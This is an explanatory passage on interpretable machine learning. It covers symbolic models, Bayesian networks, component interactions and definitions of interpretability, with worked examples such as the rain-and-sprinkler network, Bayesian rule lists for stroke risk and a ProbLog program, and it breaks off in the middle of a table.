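# Interpretable models built from symbolic parts and probabilistic inference, and why readable parts can make an unreadable whole

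## Symbolic models, probability and interaction: the basic ideas

Interpretable machine learning is the study of predictive models that people can understand by reading them. Many of these models are symbolic, meaning they consist of rules, logical formulas, named variables or short programs. A reader can say what each piece means on its own. Few rules hold without exception, so designers often attach probabilities to the pieces, and an algorithm then works out what the pieces together imply about a particular case.

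### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A model is *interpretable by construction* when its own structure is the explanation. A *post hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) sharply distinguished the two and argued that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She uses "black box" to mean a function that is either too complicated for anyone to follow or kept secret by its owner.

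An analogy with estate agents, from Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, shows what a post hoc explanation can leave out. One agent names a price for a house and gives no reason. Another adds that the price depends on the roof and the back yard. A third goes through comparable houses and shows how their roofs and yards led to the figure. A saliency map, which highlights the pixels that an image classifier used, gives about as much as the agent who mentions the roof and the yard: it shows where the evidence lies and leaves out how the classifier used it. LIME and SHAP, two popular post hoc methods, assign each input a score for its contribution to one prediction. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, describe such methods as largely heuristic, because they typically rely on sampling or local approximation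 and carry no guarantee. (Some newer post hoc methods do come with proofs, at a steep price in computing time.)

Rudin's main objection is that post hoc explanations cannot have perfect fidelity to the black box, because an explanation that matched it everywhere could simply replace it. If an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model produced them. Suppose a model predicts new arrests from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data. An explanation based on race might reproduce most of the predictions even though the model does not use race.

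Interpretability also depends on the reader. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) turn this into a test. A person works out the answer from the model's inputs, translated into terms they know, and their answer is compared with the model's own, also translated. The model is interpretable for that person if the two answers agree on every input, and partly interpretable if they agree on some. Nobody can check every combination of inputs for a sizeable model, since thirty yes-or-no inputs already allow more than a billion. A person who claims to understand such a model must therefore be relying on its structure.

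### Four symbolic models and a neural network

A *rule* is an if-then statement. Rudin gives a complete model made of three of them, which the learning algorithm CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

```
IF       male, aged 18 to 20                    arrest
ELSE IF  aged 21 to 23, 2 or 3 prior offences   arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 prior offences             arrest
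ELSE                                            no arrest
```

The rules apply in order, and the first one that fits determines the prediction. Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate on the Florida data as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that is widely used in American courts and based on more than 130 factors.

A *decision tree* arranges such conditions as branching questions. Each inner node tests a condition, and each leaf holds a prediction. Each case follows a single path from the top node to a leaf. The rule list above is a lopsided tree. Its first node tests whether the person is a man of 18 to 20. If so, the case stops at a leaf, and otherwise it goes on to the next test. Writing out every path to a leaf as a rule turns any tree into a rule list.

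A *linear score* adds up points. One system in Rudin's article estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from five items, which include one point for two or more prior arrests, one point for being 18 to 24 at release, and minus one point for being 40 or over. If no other items apply, a 20-year-old scores 1, which a table converts to a risk of 50.0%, and a 45-year-old scores −1, which converts to 11.9%.

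A *logical formula* joins conditions by AND, OR and NOT. Rudin and colleagues give a medical example, which comes out roughly as:

(woman AND high blood pressure AND congenital heart failure) OR (man AND high blood pressure AND (earlier stroke OR over 70)).

If the formula is true of a patient, the model predicts the illness.

A *neural network* passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. With invented numbers, a tiny one for the arrest problem might run:

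h₁ = max(0, 0.8 × age − 1.3 × priors + 0.2)
h₂ = max(0, −0.5 × age + 2.1 × priors − 0.7)
output = 1.1 × h₁ − 0.9 × h₂

Here age and priors still have names, but h₁ and h₂ have no particular meaning. A deep network repeatedly feeds such quantities into further layers, and Rudin attributes its opacity to this recursion.

The rule, the tree, the score and the formula are *symbolic* because they consist of symbols whose meanings people settled beforehand ("over 70", "AND", "one point") and operations that preserve those meanings. Barbiero and colleagues describe a concept as a link between a symbol and a set of examples, so someone who has the concept "red" can go from the word to red things and back. Nobody has made such a link for h₁. The border is not perfectly sharp, since a linear score with a few hundred fractional weights would be symbolic in form but hard to understand in practice.

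### The rain-and-sprinkler network

Definite rules about the world often have exceptions. For example, "If it rained or the sprinkler ran, the grass is wet" is false when a tree shelters the lawn. Probability lets us keep the rule while allowing for exceptions. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) explains that in the Bayesian interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief in an event.

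Take three yes-or-no variables: rain (R), sprinkler (S) and wet grass (W). Rain has probability 0.2. The sprinkler runs with probability 0.3, whether or not it rains. The chance of wet grass depends on both, as the third column of this table gives it:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Chance of wet grass in this case | Chance of this case | Chance of this case with wet grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 |
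| yes | no | 0.9 | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.126 |
| no | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.192 |
| yes | yes | 0.98 | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.0588 |

A *joint distribution* assigns a probability to every combination of values, which here means eight combinations. A *Bayesian network* stores it in pieces. It consists of a graph with one node per variable and arrows that never form a loop, together with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the tables gives back the joint distribution. In this network arrows run from R to W and from S to W, so the factorisation is

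P(R, S, W) = P(R) × P(S) × P(W | R, S),

where the bar means "given". The probability of rain, no sprinkler and wet grass, for instance, is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126.

The missing arrows also carry information. No arrow joins rain and sprinkler, because the two are independent. More often a missing arrow stands for *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of them does not change the probability of the other. In Heckerman's example network for detecting credit-card fraud, once an analyst knows whether the present purchase is fraudulent, the cardholder's age and sex do not help predict whether someone bought petrol on the card in the past day. Such independences save space. A joint distribution over ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,023 separate numbers, while a network in which no variable has more than three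 parents needs at most 80.

*Probabilistic inference* means computing a probability of interest from the model. To get the overall chance of wet grass, add up the four ways in which it can come about:

P(wet) = 0 + 0.126 + 0.192 + 0.0588 = 0.3768.

Suppose someone sees that the grass is wet. The *prior* probability of rain, before this evidence, was 0.2. The *posterior* probability, after it, is the share of the wet cases that include rain, which is (0.126 + 0.0588) / 0.3768, or about 0.49. If the observer then learns that the sprinkler was running, the probability of rain drops again. This effect is called explaining away.

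The figure 0.49 appears in none of the network's three tables, so a person who has read and understood all six numbers in them still has to calculate it.

### Why designers combine symbols with probability

Symbols make a model easier to read and its parts easier to reuse. A hospital that trusts the statement about stroke and blood pressure can reuse it in another model. Probability makes such statements usable when the evidence is noisy or incomplete. The entry 0.9 in the wet-grass table accounts for the sheltering tree, the faulty moisture sensor and whatever else keeps a lawn dry in the rain, without a separate rule for each. If nobody recorded whether the sprinkler ran, the network can still be used to calculate the chance of wet grass after rain by averaging over both possibilities: 0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.924. Heckerman counts this handling of missing entries among the main advantages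 of Bayesian networks.

He counts the merging of expert knowledge with data as another. Suppose a gardener's estimate of 0.9 carries about as much weight as ten observed days, with wet grass on nine of them. The grass is then wet on 24 of 30 recorded rainy days without the sprinkler. With a beta distribution as the prior, which is the usual convenient choice, the counts add, and the new estimate is (9 + 24) / (10 + 30) = 0.825. This number replaces 0.9 in the table and still represents the probability of wet grass on a rainy day without the sprinkler.

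Present motives are somewhat different, because neural networks now do most of the perceptual work. Rudin and colleagues concede that networks have the advantage on images, sound and text, where a single pixel or sample means nothing by itself. Much current research is therefore on neurosymbolic models, in which a neural network typically produces symbols and explicit logic or probability is then applied to them. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, collect the reasons that researchers gave at a French workshop in October 2026. The network does not have to learn what the designer writes in by hand, so models could be smaller and need less training data. An explicit layer of constraints can check or block an output, whereas a penalty during training only discourages it. A user can also trace a prediction back to the symbols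 behind it and correct a wrong one. The paper is a statement of positions and presents the gain in efficiency as a hypothesis. It also says plainly that the trace is faithful to the symbolic computation but does not explain how the neural network arrived at its symbols.

### Components and interactions

A *component* is one readable unit of a model, such as a rule, a weighted formula, a conditional probability table or a short program. A model is fairly easy to understand when each component contributes separately to the output, but often the effect of one component depends on others.

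Statisticians define interaction for input variables. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other (Gao and Sun, 2026, *Beyond Interaction Scores*). In motor insurance, for example, the effect of a vehicle's age on claims can differ between brands. The paper illustrates the definition with a small table of outputs for two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 to the output in every row, so the table is additive, meaning that each output is the sum of a constant, a contribution from x₁ and a contribution from x₂. The paper then changes one cell from 90 to 130. Raising x₂ now adds 60 in that row and 20 in the others, so the table is no longer additive. Similarly, an *interaction* between components occurs when the effect of one component on the output depends on other components or on their inputs.

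A staircase light with a switch at each end is about the smallest example of an interaction. The light is on when exactly one switch is up. Moving the bottom switch up turns the light on if the top switch is down, and off if the top switch is up. Each switch is simple, but describing its effect requires mentioning the other. Averaging hides that effect. If the top switch is up half the time, the light is on half the time whether the bottom switch is up or down, so the bottom switch has an average effect of zero even though moving it always changes the light. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) uses the same function with three inputs, where averaging over any one input also leaves a constant.

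The lawn is a milder case. The sprinkler raises the chance of wet grass by 0.8 without rain but by only 0.08 with rain, from 0.9 to 0.98, so the two interact by the definition. However, rain multiplies the chance that the grass stays dry by 0.1, and the sprinkler multiplies it by 0.2, each regardless of the other. With both, the chance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The two effects therefore add on the logarithm of that chance. Some interactions disappear like this on a better scale, but no scale removes the one in the staircase light, because there the effect changes direction.

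A model's components can also show an interaction that the whole model lacks. Suppose a model adds up points from its rules, and one rule adds 5 points when A and B both hold, while another adds 5 points when A holds and B does not. Both rules include B, but B makes no difference to the total because A adds 5 points either way. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), an influential account of models that sum many weighted rules, makes the general point that finding the real interactions requires an analysis of the full predictive equation, "not just individual components".

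Neural additive models rule out interactions altogether by giving each input its own small network and adding up the results. Refaeli and colleagues call this restriction severe, since many real predictions depend on combinations of inputs. For example, a model without interactions could not express the medical formula above, in which an earlier stroke changes the output only for men of 70 or under with high blood pressure.

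Most useful symbolic models will therefore have interacting components. Marra and colleagues regard neurosymbolic models as typically interpretable by design, but only if the symbolic reasoning stays below some level of complexity and the neural and symbolic parts attach the same meaning to the symbols. They also list determining when guarantees about single components extend to the complete system as an open research problem. The same problem arises for readability, where we need to know when people who can read every component of a symbolic probabilistic model can also read the whole.

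## Understanding the parts and understanding the whole

People use "interpretable" to mean several different things, and a model can be interpretable in one sense but not another. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that it had no settled meaning and proposed some narrower definitions.

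### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

*Simulatability* concerns the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. What counts as reasonable is subjective, though Lipton thinks the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. He also points out that a decision tree can have a huge number of nodes while each case passes through only a few of them, so we could measure simulatability by either the size of the model or the length of a single calculation. The two measures can differ greatly. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, so a person could follow any single prediction but could not take in the whole tree.

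A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might stand for the strength of an association. A model with anonymous or heavily engineered inputs is not decomposable, even if it is short.

*Algorithmic transparency*, in Lipton's sense, concerns training. We can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but we have no such proof for deep networks. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead uses the term for how a trained model produces its output. A nearest-neighbour classifier is transparent in this sense because it finds the most similar stored case and copies its class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's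 three notions but uses the newer meaning of this one. Nearly every symbolic model is algorithmically transparent in the newer sense, so the notion does little to distinguish readable models from unreadable ones.

Under Lipton's definitions, a simulatable model is not always decomposable, although *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats the three notions as nested. The three-line neural network for predicting arrests takes anyone with a calculator a minute to work through, but its h₁ and h₂ mean nothing. The opposite case, a model that is decomposable but not simulatable, matters more for symbolic models.

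### Twenty one-line rules

Suppose a hospital's triage model has 20 one-line rules. Each rule tests a different yes-or-no condition, such as a fever or a recent operation, and the conditions can occur in any combination. The model is decomposable because every rule has a plain meaning. But the rules can fire in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different combinations. If the prediction depends on the whole combination, a reader who spent one second on each would need about twelve days, without breaks, to go through them all.

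A model with 20 rules has about a million possible patterns of rules firing, but it is still readable if a short description covers them all. If each rule adds a fixed number of points, the reader only needs to know 20 numbers. If the model raises an alarm whenever an odd number of rules fire, one sentence describes it completely, even though the effect of each rule depends on all the others. The model becomes unreadable when no short description covers the patterns and it amounts to a table with a million rows. A nurse could still quickly look up any one patient in that table, but the whole table is far too large to take in.

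With probabilities, even a single case can become too long to follow. In the lawn example, the chance of wet grass was a sum over four combinations of rain and sprinkler. With 20 yes-or-no causes that nobody has observed, the same sum has 1,048,576 terms. Algorithms can often use independence to skip most of them. When they cannot, even a person who understands every table in the network cannot work out one answer by hand.

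### Rudin's case for small models

Rudin avoids this problem by restricting the whole model. She describes an interpretable model as one whose form is constrained so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain, such as that a risk must never fall as some variable rises. The right constraints differ between domains, so she thinks there can be no single definition of interpretability. For tables of meaningful variables, the usual constraint is sparsity, meaning few rules or few terms, because people can handle only about five to nine items at once. She values sparse models because they show how the variables act jointly, so her standard is closer to simulatability than to decomposability.

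To find such a model, an algorithm can minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (size of the model),

where size might be the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Older methods add conditions one at a time and never go back to fix a bad choice, and Rudin says they might end up with 200 conditions where 5 would do. Rudin and colleagues give an example from a classic test dataset called Monk 2. CART, an algorithm from 1984, produced a tree with 16 leaves that classified 69.44% of the test cases correctly. GOSDT, which optimises the tree as a whole, found one with 9 leaves that reached 73.15%.

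Rudin calls it a myth that small models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful variables. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data helped much more than switching algorithms, partly because it exposed errors in the data. Rudin and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that many problems have a large set of models with close to the minimum error, and that the larger this set is, the more likely it is to contain an interpretable model.

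I would not apply this evidence to every task. Rudin and colleagues define interpretability differently for images, where few people would find a model clearer because it used only a few pixels. In the 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton warned that some arguments against black boxes seem to rule out any model that could match people on complex tasks. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. The disagreement is about whether a small, accurate model exists for a given problem, which people have to find out case by case.

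Rudin and colleagues concede that a sparser model is not always easier to understand. A lender might do better with several small models, such as one for length of credit and another for past defaults, whose results feed into a larger model. The lender then has to understand how the small models combine.

### Inference equivariance and three further symmetries

The test that Barbiero and colleagues propose, which compares a person's answers with the model's, is a formal version of simulatability. They call the property it checks *inference equivariance*. Write m for the model, h for a person's mental model of it, and τ for the translation from the model's terms into the person's. The model passes for that person if, for every input x,

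τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

On the left, we run the model and translate its output. On the right, we translate the input and let the person predict.

*Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (Barbiero, Marra and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Donald Duck, who has lost the manual for his thermostat. It has a wheel with eight positions and a display that runs from 0 to 10. He turns the wheel to 6, and when he comes back, the display shows 1 and he is sweating. At 4, it shows 2 and he is comfortable. He learns to read position 6 as high heat and position 4 as medium heat. Without knowing any electronics, he can now predict his comfort from the heat or read it off the display, and both routes give the same answer. The equivariance is *local* if the routes agree only for some wheel positions and *global* if they agree for all of them.

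Checking global equivariance directly requires a table with 2ⁿ rows for n yes-or-no variables, and agreement on the training cases does not guarantee agreement on the rest. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible 10 by 10 pictures made of black or white pixels, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues mistakenly write that 2¹⁰⁰ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.

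In 2025, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues treated inference equivariance as the definition of interpretability. In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026), they call it necessary but not sufficient, because someone could predict a model's outputs without understanding how it works inside. They add three further *symmetries*, meaning transformations that preserve some structure.

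*Information invariance* requires a compressed version Z of the input X that contains far less information than X but keeps everything relevant to the output Y. This means I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X), where I measures how much information one variable provides about another. For example, telling cats from dogs does not require the brightness of each pixel.

*Concept-closure invariance* requires translations to preserve meaning. A concept here pairs a set of sentences with a set of objects. The set of objects contains everything that satisfies the sentences, and the set of sentences contains everything that holds for all the objects. Translating "black" as "noir" keeps the same objects, but translating it as "un" does not.

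*Structural invariance* requires the model to have a form that the person can reason with. The example in the 2026 paper is a probabilistic version of the staircase light, with the score

α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β,

which a standard function then turns into a probability. The score is α + β when exactly one input is on, and β otherwise. A student thinks only in sums of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. In any such sum, the scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same total as the scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). In the model these totals are 2β and 2α + 2β, so no choice of weights works unless α is zero. A researcher who also allows a term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals 1 only when both inputs are on, can match the model exactly by giving this term the weight −2α. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher and not for the student.

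The paper's hypothesis is that these four symmetries suffice. Some people doubt that interpretability can be defined mathematically, because it depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues answer that three of their four symmetries explicitly refer to a particular person, so the same definition can give different verdicts for different people.

I think inference equivariance leaves a gap that matters for large symbolic models, because it only requires that a matching mental model exist among the kinds of model the person can reason with. For someone who reasons in rules, those could include both a list of three rules and a list of three million. A limit on size would exclude the longer list, and the framework allows one, since sparsity can be among the person's structural requirements. But Barbiero and colleagues take these requirements as given, so how much a person can handle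 has to be established separately.

### Working through a few concepts

Their remedy for the exponential table is to split the model in two. One step goes from the raw input X to a small set of concepts C, and another goes from the concepts to the output:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | C) × P(C | X), summed over the values of C.

The person then checks only the step from concepts to output. If ten yes-or-no concepts replace the 100 pixels, the table shrinks from 2¹⁰⁰ rows to 1,024, and each row covers every picture with the same concept values.

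Barbiero and colleagues state a theorem that gives the conditions for such a shortcut to exist. There must be fewer concepts than inputs, and the concepts must keep the information that matters for the task. Once we know the concepts, the remaining inputs must add no information about the output. The translation must be sound for every concept and for the output.

These are substantial assumptions. The first relies on the *manifold hypothesis*, the common assumption in machine learning that high-dimensional data can be compressed into a few variables without losing relevant information. If the chosen concepts lose some of that information, the model is less accurate. The step from pixels to concepts needs a separate check, since a concept may respond to something other than what its name suggests. Each added yes-or-no concept also still doubles the number of rows in the table, so 20 concepts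 again require 1,048,576 rows.

Composition can shrink the table again. Barbiero and colleagues call interpretability a Markovian property, meaning that a person can understand one step of the inference from its immediate neighbours, without the whole chain. Suppose the model combines the 20 concepts two at a time, with each pair giving a new yes-or-no concept, until one output remains. This takes 19 steps with four rows each, or 76 rows. If the person and the model agree on all 76, they must agree on all 1,048,576 inputs, because chaining identical steps gives identical results.

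I think this is a good argument for reading a model part by part. It depends on each step having a fixed table, regardless of the rest of the model. But someone who has checked the 76 rows can work out any single case in 19 look-ups and may still not know which patients set off the alarm or whether the seventh concept ever makes a difference.

### An argument from readable parts to a readable whole

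People who believe that readable parts make a readable whole usually do not argue for it explicitly. The argument below is a reconstruction and does not appear in these words in any of the works cited above.

- Premise 1: Each component has a meaning that does not depend on the others.
- Premise 2: It is possible to work out what the components imply in combination.
- Premise 3: The symbols refer to what their names say.
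- Conclusion: Whoever understands the parts understands the whole.

A component that changes its meaning when someone adds or removes another would refute Premise 1. Lipton gives an example from linear models, where the weight on flu vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes age or immune deficiency. With invented numbers, flu cases might look like this:

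| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Young | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

A linear model that uses only vaccination gives it a weight of +9 percentage points. If we add age as an input, the weight becomes −7.5. Both weights are correct, but each describes an association *given the other inputs in the model*, so readers need to know those inputs to interpret it. The whole can still be readable when Premise 1 fails. The effect of one switch on the staircase light depends on the other switch, and people can understand the light, but only by considering the switches together.

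Premise 2 has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading requires only that the combination be computable in principle, which is true of any finite model. Barbiero and colleagues accept that, on their definition, every function is interpretable in principle. But the conclusion is about a person with limited time and memory, so the argument needs the strong reading, which requires that this person can work out the combination, perhaps with a computer's help. A class of models with readable parts but impractically long calculations would count against the strong reading, and so would people who explain every part correctly but mispredict the whole. Finding such people requires measuring the two abilities separately. A survey in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) did this for mathematical formulas by asking participants what a formula would output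 and how it would behave as one of its variables moved through an interval.

Premise 3 fails if a model gives correct answers while its symbols represent the wrong things. For example, a digit classifier might swap "zero" and "one" internally and compensate for the swap in later steps. A person who trusted the labels would follow every step and still misunderstand the model.

### Understanding one case at a time

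Defenders of large symbolic models can reply that hardly anyone needs to understand the whole. A doctor wants to know why a particular patient received a high score, and a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused the application. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) classes both simulatability and decomposability as *global* understanding of how the model makes predictions in general. *Local* understanding concerns a single prediction, and defenders claim that it may be enough if it is available on demand.

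Symbolic models are well suited to explaining individual decisions. Rudin notes that a logical model can be large while each explanation is small, as in a decision tree with a million leaves but only 20 questions per case. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a thermostat with 365 knobs, only one of which works on any given day, and a light that shows which one. They also describe a self-driving car in which a neural network processes the scene and produces concepts, such as whether an ambulance is present, together with weights for a simple linear model. An ambulance might get a weight of 2 in favour of braking. The linear model then uses these to decide whether to brake, and a passenger could check the sum.

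Local explanations have a poor reputation, mostly because of post hoc methods. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that most available methods give explanations that are, at best, reliable locally and misleading globally. A path through a decision tree, by contrast, is exact for that case because it is the calculation the model performed.

An explanation of one case still covers only the cases that follow the same path. If a bank refuses an applicant aged 24 and she asks what would happen at 25, the answer may lie on a different path with different questions. An auditor may want to know whether the model ever treats two people differently because of their sex. Reading a thousand paths out of a million would not settle this, although a computer might be able to search the rest. I don't think understanding one case at a time is enough for these purposes.

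The thermostat with 365 knobs has a similar problem, because understanding the whole year requires knowing how the thermostat selects the knob. In the car, a neural network selects the formula. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that when the weights depend on the input, nobody can know in advance how the model will behave on new data. They suggest having the network select from a fixed memory of parameter settings, which people can inspect beforehand. An auditor could then read every formula the car might use for braking, but still wouldn't know which one it will use on a particular street.

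## Rules and logic with probabilities attached

A number attached to a rule can mean different things in different types of model. In a Bayesian rule list, it is the estimated risk among the cases that reach the rule. In a probabilistic logic program, it is the chance that the rule takes effect on a given occasion. In a neurosymbolic predictor, the rule usually has no number, and a neural network supplies probabilities for the symbols in the rule.

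### Bayesian rule lists

Doctors use short scores to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CHADS₂, for example, gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or a similar event. Researchers picked those factors and points largely by hand. In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) tried to learn an equally short model from the insurance records of 12,586 American patients, 1,786 of whom had a stroke within a year of their diagnosis.

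Their method first searches the records for candidate conditions. The records covered 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, as well as age and sex. A standard algorithm collects each condition and each pair of conditions that occurs often enough. This left about 2,200 candidates. The final list can use only these, so the remaining task is to choose some and put them in order.

The next part of the model is a prior over whole lists, defined by a procedure for drawing a list at random. The procedure draws the number of rules from a Poisson distribution with mean λ. For each rule, it draws the number of conditions from another Poisson distribution with mean η, then picks one of the unused candidates of that size, all with equal probability. It cuts both distributions off where the candidates run out. Letham and colleagues set λ to 3 and η to 1 because they wanted a list about as complex as CHADS₂.

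The likelihood measures how well a list sorts the patients. Each patient belongs to the first rule that applies to them. If a rule catches *a* patients who had a stroke and *b* who did not, and every level of risk is equally probable beforehand, the rule contributes the factor

a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

For eight patients, four of whom had a stroke, the likelihood with no rules is 4! × 4! / 9!, or 1/630. A rule that separates the two groups perfectly raises it to 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25. A useless rule, which puts two patients of each kind on each side, lowers it to 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/900. The likelihood therefore already penalizes useless rules. The prior penalizes any added rule, since it spreads its probability over some 2,200 candidates, and a particular extra rule has to make the data roughly a thousand times more probable to be worth including. With thousands of patients, a good rule easily does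 this.

The posterior probability of a list is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. Nobody can calculate this for every list, because there are about 10²⁰ ways to order six rules out of 2,200. The algorithm instead wanders among lists. At each step it proposes to move a rule, add one or remove one. It tends to accept changes that raise the posterior and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, at rates that make it visit each list in proportion to its posterior probability in the long run. Most runs took 50,000 steps. From the lists visited, Letham and colleagues kept the most probable one whose length and number of conditions per rule were close to the average. One of their results, slightly reworded, was:

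```
IF       paralysis of one side, over 60           58.9%
ELSE IF  cerebrovascular disorder                 47.8%
ELSE IF  transient ischaemic attack               23.8%
ELSE IF  narrowed or blocked carotid artery,
         without infarction                       15.8%
ELSE IF  altered consciousness, over 60           16.0%
ELSE IF  70 or younger                             4.6%
ELSE                                               8.7%
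```

The percentages are estimated risks of a stroke within a year. This list has six rules although the prior favoured about three, so enough data can override the prior.

Letham and colleagues scored each model by the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with a stroke a higher risk than one without. Guessing scores 0.5. Their lists scored 0.756, CHADS₂ 0.721, and two standard decision-tree learners 0.704 each. Random forests, which average many trees, scored 0.774. Logistic regression, a kind of weighted sum, scored 0.767 and trained in about three seconds, while the lists took 21 minutes, but Letham and colleagues did not count it among the interpretable models. In these 2015 results from a single database, a short list came close to the best methods of the time.

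The third rule gives a risk of 23.8% for patients who have had a transient ischaemic attack (a "mini-stroke"). The original also gives an interval from 19.5% to 28.4%, and its width implies that the estimate comes from roughly 350 patients. But the rule applies only to patients who did not match the first two, so 23.8% is not the risk for everyone who has had a mini-stroke.

The method can also predict by averaging over all the lists it visited after the early steps. This raised the score from 0.756 to 0.775, about the same as the score for random forests. Letham and colleagues wrote that the averaged classifier is no longer interpretable. Each list in the average is as easy to read as the one above, so this is an early example of readable parts in an unreadable whole. Letham and colleagues suggested showing the user several of the lists as example explanations, but none of these lists produces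 the prediction by itself.

### Newer rule learners

Much of the later work replaces sampling with exact search. CORELS, the algorithm behind the three-rule arrest model, also starts from mined candidates, but it discards families of lists once a bound proves that none of them can be the best. The list it returns is therefore provably the best for its objective. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes further variants. Some use general logic solvers and minimise the total number of conditions instead of the number of rules. Others build rules during the search instead of mining them beforehand.

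It is unclear how much accuracy improves with better search. Letham and colleagues thought that greedy methods, which add one condition at a time, made models much less accurate. They tested this on finished games of noughts and crosses, where X can win in eight ways. Their method found all eight and classified every board correctly, while the two greedy tree learners classified 94% and 90% correctly. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) argues the opposite, that greedy solutions often turn out to be optimal or close to it when the optimum is computed, and expects better search to have trouble beating them consistently. If that is right, the main benefit of exact search may be the proof that no better list can be made from the same candidates.

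Generating candidate rules is another bottleneck. *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (2025) uses a neural network to propose them. On its largest test, this cut the candidates for CORELS from 275,003 to 1,409 and the running time from 1,258 seconds to about 5, while accuracy rose from 85.4% to 87.3%. Other researchers train the entire rule list as a neural network and read the rules off at the end. Dierckx presents one such method, RL-Net, in *Rule Induction and Approximate Symbolic Guidance in Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), and reports that its accuracy varies a lot with the random starting weights. She thinks the order of the rules makes this worse, because the first rule learned strongly influences all later ones. NeuRules, a later method, starts with a loose order and gradually makes it strict.

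*Falling Trees* (2026) extends the idea of keeping many lists to models that rank cases by risk, including falling rule lists, in which the risk can only decrease from one line to the next. It looks for all models whose score is within a small margin of the best. Users can then choose one of them, which stays readable, unlike an average of several models.

### ProbLog and the rain-and-sprinkler program

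A rule list uses one rule per case. In a logic program, several rules can apply to the same case, and one rule can use the conclusion of another. ProbLog, a programming language from 2007, adds probabilities to such programs. The rain-and-sprinkler network takes four lines:

```
0.2::rain.
0.3::sprinkler.
0.9::wet :- rain.
0.8::wet :- sprinkler.
```

The sign ":-" means "if". The first two lines are *probabilistic facts*. Each is an independent coin flip, and "rain" is true with probability 0.2. According to the ProbLog manual, a rule with a probability is shorthand for a definite rule plus an extra fact. The third line therefore means "the grass is wet if it rains and the rain gets through", with a separate coin that lands on "gets through" 90% of the time. In total, the program flips four coins.

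A *world* is one outcome of all the flips, and its weight is the product of their probabilities. Nothing is uncertain within a world, so the rules either prove that the grass is wet or do not. The probability of a query is the total weight of the worlds in which it is provable. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) describes the naive way to compute it, which is to check every world and add up the weights of those that pass.

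Facts in a program can depend on one another even when its coins are independent. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) gives a version of the lawn example in which the program flips separate coins for cloud and humidity, and rain occurs when it is both cloudy and humid. Rain therefore depends on humidity.

There are two ways to prove that the grass is wet. The proof by rain needs two coins to succeed, with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The proof by sprinkler has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Adding them gives 0.42, but the network gave 0.3768. Sorting the 16 worlds by the proofs that hold in them shows where the difference comes from:

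| Proof by rain | Proof by sprinkler | Worlds | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
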